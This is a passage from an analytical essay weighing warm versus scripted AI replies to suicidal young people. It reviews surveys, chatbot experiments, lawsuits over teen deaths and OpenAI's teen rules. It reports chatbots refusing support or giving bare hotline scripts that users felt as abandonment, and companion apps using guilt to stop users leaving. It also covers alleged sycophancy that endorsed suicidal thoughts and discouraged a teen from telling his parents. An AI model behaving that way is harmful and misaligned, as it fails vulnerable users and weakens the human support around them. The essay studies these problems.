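| Empathised and gave advice | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.46 |

Empathy was associated with more open replies only when the counsellor expressed empathy and nothing else. Adding a kind sentence to a closed question or to advice made no detectable difference. This seems to count against reply C, which expresses concern and then asks two yes-or-no questions, though the result may partly reflect that closed questions invite short answers. An assistant still has good reason to ask whether someone is thinking about suicide, even if the answer is a single word.

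Suicide was also a minor topic in these chats. Only three of the 56 techniques counsellors used while discussing it were empathy on its own. The most encouraging result in the table therefore comes almost entirely from conversations about friends, school, parents and sex. It supports the claim that young people say more to someone who sounds concerned, but it can't show that they do so in a suicidal crisis.

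Human helpers can sound scripted too. LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, interviewed 39 people in Oregon aged 18 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text service. They liked writing privately and being able to edit their words, but many disliked generic replies. One had texted about four times and said "it's the same deal every time". Another received praise for being brave enough to reach out but felt the counsellor had not really read her message. Others described supportive conversations, and some had had both good and bad ones.

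These young adults would probably find Reply B familiar. They complained less about a lack of kind words than about words that could have been said to anyone. An assistant that is warm by most definitions could still fail in that way.

### What adults with mental health problems say about chatbots

The most detailed evidence on chatbots comes from adults. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 Americans who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support in the past year. The researchers wrote the questions after analysing 230 Reddit posts on the subject. Participants were 38 on average. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71.3% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

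The most common reason people gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone else (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Practical obstacles were less common. Some had wanted professional help but could not afford it (30.7%) or could not get it soon enough (29.2%). Others (21.3%) feared what might happen if they told a professional, including one person who was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's and had nobody to look after him during a hospital stay.

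Participants then reported how often AI had behaved in each of 15 ways, and what had happened during or after the conversations. Warmth (r = 0.36) and help with organising one's thoughts (0.35) correlated with good outcomes, such as feeling calmer or less alone. Generic or repetitive replies correlated with bad outcomes, such as feeling worse or more stuck (0.37), almost as strongly as sycophancy did (0.39). The analysis adjusted for distress, suicidal thoughts and how much people used AI.

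These correlations are moderate. Warmth and good outcomes share roughly 13% of their variation, estimated by squaring the correlation. Even that may be an overestimate, because respondents reported how often AI had been "warm and appropriately validating". Few people would call a reply that upset them appropriate, so the question partly measures whether the outcome was good.

When participants rated how important seven qualities were in an AI's emotional support, warmth came last:

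| Quality | Average importance (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- |
| Honesty about uncertainty and limitations | 4.46 |
| Openness about limits to privacy | 4.34 |
| Practical guidance | 4.31 |
| Respectful pushback | 4.21 |
| Noticing a crisis | 4.16 |
| Asking what kind of help the user wants | 4.07 |
| Warmth that fits the situation | 3.99 |

This ranking is easy to overinterpret, because all seven averages are within half a point of each other and a score of 4 means "very important". The ranking would matter if a developer had to choose between honesty and warmth, but reply C is both honest and warm. The high score for privacy also fits the research on why young people keep quiet.

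Figueroa heard some similar wishes from young people, many of whom wanted chatbots to agree less and challenge them more, though some also wanted wording closer to a friend's text message. When one teenager was anxious and had a racing heart, Snapchat's chatbot gave them a list of things to try, but the breathing exercise it suggested did not help much.

In the survey, people whose AI had more often suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). Suggestions of professional or crisis support showed no clear link with contacting a professional (1.09, interval 0.66 to 1.86) or a trusted person (0.91, interval 0.59 to 1.39). Surprisingly, suggesting a friend was more strongly related to contacting a professional than suggesting a professional was.

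Professional referrals may have shown no clear effect because they are so routine that people stop noticing them. Among participants, 89.1% had received one. Most were also already in treatment, so a suggestion to seek professional help gave them little new information. However, the intervals are wide enough to include a modest effect.

All these findings are correlations from a single survey that relied on people's memories of the past year. An assistant is more likely to suggest contacting a friend if the user has mentioned one, and a user with a good friend is more likely to contact that friend anyway. People whose conversations went well may remember them as warmer than they were. Generic replies could even be a result of people's worse state rather than a cause of it, if what they write triggers a cautious stock response.

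### How people ranked replies to a suicidal message

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to someone who tells a chatbot that they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. The highest-ranked reply was to acknowledge the user and then show standard crisis resources, ahead of showing the resources immediately, before continuing the conversation. Participants were divided on connecting the user to a human straight away, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

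The researchers compared three replies that gave resources or handed the user over with three that relied more on conversation. They subtracted the first group's average rank from the second's, so a positive score means a preference for resources and handover. The largest possible score is 3.

| Participants | Preference for resources or handover |
| --- | --- |
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
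| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more risk markers | +0.07 |

The people most likely to receive such a reply were the least keen on escalation. Their score near zero means they were evenly divided between the two groups of replies, not that they rejected escalation. People can also be wrong about what would keep them safe, and a person who wants to die may dislike escalation because it would stop them.

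None of the six options was truly cold. None resembled the refusal in reply A, and even the one that immediately showed resources continued the conversation afterwards, whereas reply B stops after giving them. The ranking is good evidence that people want acknowledgement as well as a helpline number, but we can infer little from it about how much harm a refusal would do.

Adults are also a poor guide to what a 15-year-old would do. An adult can usually see a doctor without telling the family, while a minor may need a parent's money, transport or consent. For many teenagers, seeking help means telling the people they are afraid of burdening. Referrals may therefore work less well for minors than for adults, or better if a caring parent is nearby. Even within this survey, younger participants reported more bad outcomes, although they did not use AI more often.

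### Refusals and bare hotline numbers

Most research on cold replies is small and qualitative. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Their definition of refusal covered both flat statements that the chatbot could not help and replies that steered the user towards another subject. Thirteen of the 32 users had experienced a refusal when seeking support.

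Several users took refusals personally. One felt shame when told a subject was off limits, and another said being refused was like losing a friend. One user felt "kind of betrayed" despite knowing it was only a machine following safety rules. A professional thought someone who already felt hopeless would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that simply giving a crisis number could feel as if the AI were hanging up.

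Tang and colleagues describe such moments as ruptures in a supportive relationship. Much of the hurt came from the assistant's sudden change from attentive to impersonal. This complicates the third premise, because the earlier warmth helped make the refusal painful. A developer could avoid the shock by making the assistant cool from the start, so that users expect less of it, or by having it keep expressing concern while it declines. The users interviewed clearly wanted the second. But a teenager whose first message is about suicide has not yet received any warmth from the assistant, and the study can't show how that teenager would react.

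The users' average ratings were milder than their stories. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the refusals they read about at 3.64 and professionals rated them at 4.07. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. Participants expected the long-term effects (4.07) to be better than the short-term ones (3.49). The researchers took most of the examples from complaints in the news and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals may be less upsetting.

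*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that when a safety system abruptly cuts off an intimate conversation with a stock refusal, it may leave a severely distressed user alone at the worst moment. A measure meant to prevent physical harm could then cause psychological harm, which might raise the physical risk. Each step is plausible, but the paper does not test any of them.

Some evidence suggests that people ignore bare referrals. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though chatbots had referred them to one, and some found the referral distressing. The interviews may understate how often referrals work, because these people had chosen to talk to a chatbot, and anyone who called the line and got what they needed may have been less likely to be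 in the study.

Some of the reluctance to contact crisis lines comes from fears about the lines themselves, not from the chatbot's tone. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed would not call 988, the American crisis line, for fear that it would track her location or send the police. Several young adults in the Oregon study also worried about losing their anonymity. LaForge and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of conversations with Crisis Text Line, one of the largest services, lead to a response from police or emergency medical services. An assistant could tell a frightened teenager this if it were not limited to a fixed script that gives only a phone number.

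There is no direct evidence for minors. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for Crisis Text Line, report that no research has examined whether young people use the resources that chatbots recommend. Nor has any study followed young users over time to see how chatbots affect their suicide risk or help-seeking. A related experiment, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), counts how many times a user can turn down outside help before the chatbot stops recommending it, but does not measure what a person would do next.

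To test tone directly, researchers could randomly assign young people who seek support from a supervised chatbot to replies like B or C, and ask a week later whether they had told anyone how they felt. If 30% had done so after reply B and 40% after reply C, a trial with about 360 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hard part would be running the trial ethically, because staff would have to watch every conversation and step in when someone was in danger. Their help would also reduce the difference between the groups.

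### The case for a script

A fixed script has advantages in a crisis. It gives every user the same correct helpline number, however long the conversation has lasted, and it rules out a reply that agrees with a teenager who says nobody would notice their death. A developer can also have clinicians check the exact wording in advance.

The professionals in the study by Tang and colleagues mostly supported referring people to human help, though they saw that a referral could feel like abandonment. One argued that deferring to professionals is safest because nobody knows how a user will interpret what the AI writes. A user who had been angry about a referral came to think that ChatGPT had been right, though he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. Another user preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirection because she could at least tell when a safety rule had interrupted the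 conversation.

Chatbots' judgement of tone is another reason for caution. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal statements and consistently overrated those that sounded warm or validating, including some that suicide experts considered inappropriate. An assistant that improvises its replies may therefore choose a kind sentence over a useful one. Zuromski and colleagues also share the concern that young people may put off seeking help because a chatbot already seems helpful.

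These are good arguments for scripting the important parts of a reply, such as the phone number and the question about safety, but weaker ones for removing concern from it. The reply that adults ranked highest was close to a script, with an acknowledgement added at the start. A developer can write and check a sentence of concern in advance as easily as a phone number. That sentence would probably do less good than a response to what the teenager had written, since young adults who texted crisis lines quickly noticed stock phrases, but the reply would stay almost as predictable as the script.

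## Emotional dependence: what it is and whether warmth causes it

The argument's fourth premise is that any emotional dependence warmth causes does less harm than a cold reply, or can be prevented in other ways. In experiments with adults, chatbots that behaved like companions made people somewhat more attached to them. It is unclear whether plain concern has the same effect, and no published experiment seems to have followed minors long enough to find out.

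### What counts as dependence

A teenager is emotionally dependent on an assistant if she finds it hard to stop using it, or if it has taken the place of people she would otherwise confide in. Dependence is different from frequent use, such as talking to the assistant every evening. It is also different from attachment, which means she would be sad to lose the assistant, and from benefit, such as sleeping better after using it. She could use an assistant daily for a year without becoming dependent, or become dependent within a few bad weeks.

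Researchers' questionnaires only partly separate these. Two large experiments provide most of the causal evidence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a scale about dependence on other people, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) adapted questions from research on human relationships.

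| Study | Measure | What participants rated | What else could raise the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | Emotional dependence | Distress at being apart from the chatbot, and a feeling of needing it | A pleasant daily habit |
| Fang and colleagues | Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life | Little else |
| Kirk and colleagues | Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations are over | Having enjoyed them |
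| Kirk and colleagues | Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and having used its information or advice | Good advice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal thoughts | Trust |

Only the problematic use scale includes questions directly about harm. Someone who took the AI's suggestion to call a friend would score higher on the reliance measure than someone who ignored it. None of the five measures covers whether the chatbot has replaced a person, though both teams also asked participants about their contact with family and friends.

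Kirk and colleagues also borrow addiction research's distinction between liking something and wanting it. The two usually go together in a good friendship, but a person with an addiction keeps wanting something they enjoy less and less.

Dependence is also hard to tell from benefit in individual conversations. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who talked to AI companions, participants tended to express dependence after they had disclosed a problem and received support. One had found the advice useful and planned to come back for more, as most people would with a good doctor. Another felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else", but that person may well have had no one else before they started using the chatbot.

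### Lonely people and warm chatbots

Surveys often find that people who turn to chatbots for company are lonelier than people who don't. Chatbots may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also be more likely to turn to chatbots (reverse causation).

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely. Half of the lonely teenagers start using a warm chatbot, as do a tenth of the other 800. The chatbot has no effect on anybody's loneliness. Of its 180 users, 100 (56%) are lonely, compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%). Someone who surveyed these teenagers would find loneliness more than four times as common among users, and could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the chatbot.

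The same correlation could appear even if the chatbot made some users less lonely. If it relieved the loneliness of a quarter of its lonely users, 42% of users would still be lonely, more than three times the share among non-users.

Lonely young people seem to choose AI more often. Lonely children in the Common Sense Media survey were more likely to discuss their feelings with it, and adolescents with weaker family relationships were keener on the relational chatbot in the Denver study. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people and humanlike AI, cites similar findings that loneliness and depression in adults can be associated with seeking companionship from a chatbot. Chatbot use could also deepen loneliness, since a lonely teenager who finds comfort in a chatbot may make less effort with classmates.

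Personal accounts have the same weakness as surveys. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions relevant to teenagers and companion chatbots, and describes how emotional support can develop into attachment, then into dependence and less time with other people. These accounts are good evidence that this happens to some users. But people mostly write about overreliance when something has gone wrong, so the posts can't show how common it is or whether the chatbot's manner was responsible.

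### The OpenAI and MIT experiment

Randomised experiments avoid reverse causation, because chance decides who gets which chatbot. Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned American adults to one of three versions of ChatGPT and one of three kinds of conversation. Participants agreed to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study, and their average age was about 40.

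One version was ordinary ChatGPT in text. The other two used voice and had different instructions. The neutral voice was more professional, while the engaging voice was more responsive and expressive in both its intonation and what it said. Some participants talked about whatever they liked. Others received a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

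| Comparison | Difference in emotional dependence after four weeks (scale of 1 to 5) | Did chance decide who was in each group? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.11 | Yes |
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.07 | Yes |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | −0.06 | Yes |
| Longer daily use (one standard deviation more) | +0.10 | No |

These differences are small. Most participants had very little dependence to begin with, and the average after the first week was 1.45 on the five-point scale. People who used the chatbot for longer were also lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and had more problematic use.

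The link with longer use, the study's best-known result, is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants chose how long to talk, so reverse causation is possible again. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and also been lonelier in the fourth. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

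The comparison between the two voices is the closest to a test of warmth, and it gives little support to the idea that warmth causes dependence. Relative to text, people using the engaging voice scored slightly lower on dependence than those using the neutral one. Among people who talked for longer each day, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use than text was. Fang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the neutral voice more often failed to offer support. They argue that responding too little to someone who plainly needs support can do harm, and that chatbots should handle emotional conversations without encouraging dependence.

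However, people spent more time with the engaging voice, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The main analysis adjusted for this difference. If longer use causes dependence, the adjustment hides part of the engaging voice's effect.

An automated classifier rated 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. At ordinary levels of use, the text chatbot's users also had the highest dependence scores. But typing differs from speaking in many other ways, including privacy, so it is hard to know how much the wording contributed.

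One exploratory result bears directly on the difference between reply C, which expresses concern, and reply D, which claims feelings. Participants who thought the chatbot recognised their negative emotions and cared about them spent more time with other people by the end of the study. Those who thought it shared their emotions, or who saw it as a friend, were more dependent on it. This is roughly what defenders of reply C would hope for, but the associations are tiny, the researchers examined many of them, and people who already depended on the chatbot may have been readier to believe it shared their feelings.

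### Varying how strongly a model seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a larger experiment that controlled the chatbot's manner more precisely. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, and trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Adding more of the vector made the model behave more like someone seeking a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model's manner colder and more formal.

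The researchers used five doses, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a dose, to emotional or political conversations, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier sessions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 91% of those who started reached the end. The table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

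| Outcome | Difference made by relationship-seeking |
| --- | --- |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points out of 100 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| How helpful the conversations were | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
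| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10) |

This is the best evidence that a chatbot's manner causes attachment. Participants were paid to take part, so some of their sadness at the end may have had little to do with the chatbot, but that applies at every dose and can't explain the difference between doses. The small increase in comfort with sharing personal thoughts also gives the third premise a little experimental support.

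The attachment brought no measurable benefit or harm to health, and the narrow intervals make a large average effect in either direction unlikely over four weeks. The relationship-seeking models improved people's moods slightly more after each conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They were also 11 points more engaging than the cold models in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

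Attachment and enjoyment both peaked at +0.5 on the relationship-seeking scale and were lower at +1, where people may have found the chatbot's displays of emotion off-putting. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale, the median 2025 model scored +0.28, which is worryingly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues looked for early signs of dependence by tracking whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Relationship-seeking models increased the share of people with this pattern from roughly 21% to 25%, or one additional person for every 23 who used them. Among people who had emotional conversations with these models, the increase was one additional person for every 11.

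If both trends were random noise, about a quarter of participants would show this pattern by chance, so the 23% does not estimate how many people became dependent. The difference between the models is more informative but also uncertain, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The study also measured wanting with a single weekly question about sadness, which falls far short of measuring whether people were unable to stop.

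The main difficulty for premise 4 is that each dose combined many behaviours. A higher dose brought more warmth, but also more humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of personal investment in the user. It also made the model more sycophantic, with its sycophancy score rising from 37% to 89% in tests over a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. The most relationship-seeking model therefore resembled replies D and E, while the coldest was closer to A and B. No group received anything like reply C, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot that expresses concern and is plain about being an AI would cause less attachment.

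The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of the model's relationship-seeking. If a developer makes an assistant impersonal but still lets teenagers discuss their troubles with it, this may prevent less reliance than expected. To remove most of the reliance, the developer might have to stop those conversations, which would harm a teenager with nobody else to tell much more than an impersonal manner would.

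The length of exposure also mattered. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 people talked to one of the same models in a single session. A month later, those who had used a relationship-seeking model were no more likely than the others to want AI companionship. This gives some support to the view that an assistant can be warm in a crisis without causing lasting dependence. But a crisis is more intense than a paid conversation with a research chatbot, and a teenager who felt understood during one has a good reason to return the next night.

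### Newer experiments and the missing trials of minors

More recent evidence on whether AI companions are addictive is mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A daily activity can therefore become a habit without offering affection. But people don't usually confide in a word game, and a habit is a smaller worry than the loss of human support.

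The same paper describes an audit of how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. Five used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt or hints that the user would miss something, and these kept people talking for longer. A developer can remove such tactics and still let the assistant show concern. The rule would need careful wording so that an assistant could still delay a goodbye to ask a suicidal teenager whether they are safe.

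None of these experiments tested minors, and *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* warns that findings from adults do not automatically carry over to them. It suggests that humanlike systems affect adolescents more because of their stage of development. This is plausible, since teenagers are still learning how friendships work and are often very sensitive to acceptance and rejection. The adult data show no sign of a stronger effect at younger ages. In the OpenAI and MIT experiment, older participants became slightly more dependent than younger ones, but the youngest were 18 and the trend may not extend to a 13-year-old.

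### The case for restraint

The case for limiting relational language with minors is strong even on this evidence. Kirk and colleagues showed that a few minutes of it a day causes attachment in ordinary adults, and they found no improvement in wellbeing. Children may be more susceptible and can use a chatbot for hours. The average effect is modest, but the number of users is very large. If a million teenagers used relationship-seeking models and the adult figure of one in 23 applied to them, about an additional 43,000 would come to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less.

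Companies also have reasons to make their models too companionable. They often train models on people's ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking is most appealing. A company that relies on those ratings will overestimate how much users will like a relationship-seeking model after a month. Attachment also seems to increase demand, since people were more interested in AI companionship after using relationship-seeking models for a month.

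Some effects would take too long to appear for a four-week trial to detect them. A 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may get less practice at making up with friends, and nobody would notice the difference for years. If she later becomes suicidal, she may be used to telling the chatbot and no one else. Someone who accepts all this could reasonably limit relational language now and wait for better evidence before relaxing the limits.

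These are mostly arguments against replies like D. They count against reply C only if concern itself causes a good part of the attachment, which is possible but untested. Time limits, a ban on claims of friendship and the removal of manipulative goodbyes would all still allow a concerned reply in a crisis. Fang and colleagues propose that a chatbot become more distant as a person's use increases and encourage them to see other people. That would target heavy users better than a rule for everyone under 18, but the heaviest users could then get the most distant replies when they are in crisis.

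The second half of premise 4, that there are other ways to prevent dependence, is therefore better supported than the first. Nobody has measured the harm from dependence or the harm from cold replies well enough to say which is larger.

### Three deaths and the lawsuits

Much of the public concern about dependence comes from a few deaths. According to Moen (2026), *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a summary of court records up to 25 October 2026, no court has found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Most of the claims below are therefore allegations. Suicide also rarely has a single cause.

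In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida. She alleged that he died as a result of extensive and deeply intimate interactions with the app's chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The lawsuit described a romantic role-play in which a character from a television series told him that it loved him.

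The companies argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred the whole case and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she held that the app was a product for the claims about defects in its design. According to Moen, the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case for good on 15 October. The terms are not on the public record, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

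If the allegations are accurate, the main fault was that the app used extreme relational language with a child, and ordinary concern played a much smaller part. Garcia also complained in the lawsuit that the app did not verify ages or provide reporting tools, so there was little to alert an adult. Banning romantic role-play with minors would have addressed much of what she described without requiring an assistant to be cold.

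Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous September. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They describe ChatGPT as overwhelmingly friendly, always available and always validating, and allege that it presented itself as a friend who knew him better than his family did. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case, they also allege that it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents about them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

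OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

Both accounts could be partly true. A chatbot can recommend help 100 times and undermine that recommendation in the rest of the conversation. If OpenAI's count is right, Adam Raine had already received the hotline script in reply B repeatedly, and it was not enough. The worst allegations concern secrecy and agreement. A concerned reply that pressed him to tell his parents would have been warmer than what the family describes. The case also suggests that repeated referrals do not replace making sure that another person knows about the distress.

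Sophie Rottenberg's death is harder for defenders of warmth to explain. She was 29, and her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about her in *The New York Times* in August 2025. For months Sophie had confided in ChatGPT, which she had prompted to play a therapist called Harry. By her mother's account, it was kind to her and repeatedly suggested professional help. She was seeing a human therapist but hid her suicidal thoughts in those sessions. About two months before she died, she told her parents she was suicidal, but they learned how much she had told ChatGPT only when they found the conversations after her death.

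Reiley argued that ChatGPT made it easier for her daughter to hide how bad things were, and that a human therapist who heard the same things might have acted on them. She did not claim that ChatGPT killed her daughter. The faults she alleged were secrecy and the lack of any way to involve a human, in a conversation that seems to have been much closer to reply C than to reply D. Warmth may have made the secrecy more comfortable. But McGillivray and colleagues found that many people hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists without a chatbot's help, so if ChatGPT had been colder, Reiley's daughter might have told nobody.

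The number of lawsuits against OpenAI has since grown, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of them, including the Raine case. Of the eight that the plaintiffs' lawyers described in their request, five concerned deaths and two concerned minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the main allegations. They include reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, which are complaints about ChatGPT agreeing with users more than about it being kind to them.

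Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen cases by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. In August, the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, and the litigation could take years. Florida sued in June, and eight state attorneys general filed suits in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the October suits as echoing earlier claims against Meta.

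One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT led his son to believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). If that is right, the fault was again that the chatbot reinforced a hopeless belief, as reply E does.

### When a companion disappears

Withdrawing a chatbot can also do harm once a person has become attached to it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a chatbot app meant for adults, removed erotic role-play from it. Many users complained that their companion had turned cold or become someone else, and moderators of a Reddit forum for users posted details of suicide-prevention services. The company restored the feature for existing users the next month.

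Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied the reaction. They found that users who felt their companion's identity had changed tended to mourn it as a loss and to value the new version less. The study is good evidence that these users felt real grief, but it doesn't show how long the grief lasted or how many users came to serious harm. The loss of a sexual partner, even an artificial one, is also a poor model for a change in how an assistant talks to a 15-year-old.

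In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit. This was a much gentler ending than Replika's, though a month is still short for a teenager who has talked to the same character for a year. No published study seems to have followed these users, so it is unknown how many grieved, turned to friends or moved to another chatbot. Researchers missed a rare chance to learn about dependence in minors.

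Companions can also disappear for commercial reasons. Dupré reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, so its remaining users can't be sure their characters will survive. The risk of a painful loss is a good reason to discourage strong attachments before they form, but not to turn suddenly cold towards someone who is already attached.

In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants could take extra time after four weeks to say goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other warmth levels. People who chose to say goodbye may have differed between the groups, so the difference may not be due to the chatbot's warmth. Still, a company that has to end a teenager's access to a companion would be wise to give plenty of notice, help them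 find a person to talk to, and keep the chatbot's last messages kind.

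## What rules on emotional dependence forbid

The wording of the rules against dependence mostly contradicts the argument's fifth premise, that such rules remove ordinary concern along with claims of friendship. OpenAI's rules for teenagers and the laws of Oregon, Washington and Colorado forbid companion-like replies such as D but allow concerned ones such as C. But some exemptions reward companies whose chatbots stay silent about suicide, Connecticut's law is much harder to comply with, and none of these laws penalises a company for an impersonal tone.

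### OpenAI's rules for teenagers

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first version, from May 2024, the company told the assistant not to refuse to discuss mental health and to give users room to talk about their feelings. In its example of a bad reply to a suicidal user, the assistant apologised, said it could not provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to someone else. At first, then, OpenAI treated a reply very like the colder one as a mistake.

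In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments: ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first even when that conflicts with other goals, encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, treat teenagers neither as small children nor as adults, and set clear expectations. None of these requires a cold tone, but a developer who thinks warmth is risky could use the first to justify one by arguing that safety outranks warmth.

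OpenAI tightened its rules on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that switches on automatically if its system estimates that a user is under 18 or the user gives an age from 13 to 17. The earlier rules blocked romantic and sexualised role-play. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should now also avoid romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence, and never imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The announcement does not separately ban ChatGPT from calling itself a friend, but a chatbot can hardly claim friendship without implying feelings.

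The ban on implied feelings is the only one that could affect reply C, which opens with "I'm really sorry". A model trained to avoid every hint of feeling might drop that courtesy, and would be even more likely to drop "I'm worried about you". A developer can avoid this by writing about the user instead of the assistant: "That sounds really painful, and it matters that you're safe tonight." The transparent chatbot in the Denver study did roughly this, and adolescents still found it helpful. So even a strict reading of the ban removes only a few words of warmth.

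OpenAI reorganised the whole Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work people can rely on. The company also retired much of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that OpenAI had removed mentions of kindness and cut back a full section on loving humanity. He called this a mistake, arguing that loving humanity is not a matter of style, though he considered the two versions similar in practice.

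The new definition of care describes a conscientious professional more than a kind one. A conscientious professional would still write something like reply C, since anyone trained to talk to suicidal people learns to show concern. But if a nervous colleague wants to delete a kind sentence, a developer who wants to keep it now has less text to cite that explicitly supports keeping it.

Teenagers can also make ChatGPT for Teens warmer. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, written for Common Sense Media, Torney and Radesky found that a teenager could choose a "friendly" style and turn up the warmth and enthusiasm, even on an account linked to a parent's with parental controls on. They see a possible conflict with the rule on dependence, because a warm voice may strongly affect a teenager regardless of the model's statements about its own nature.

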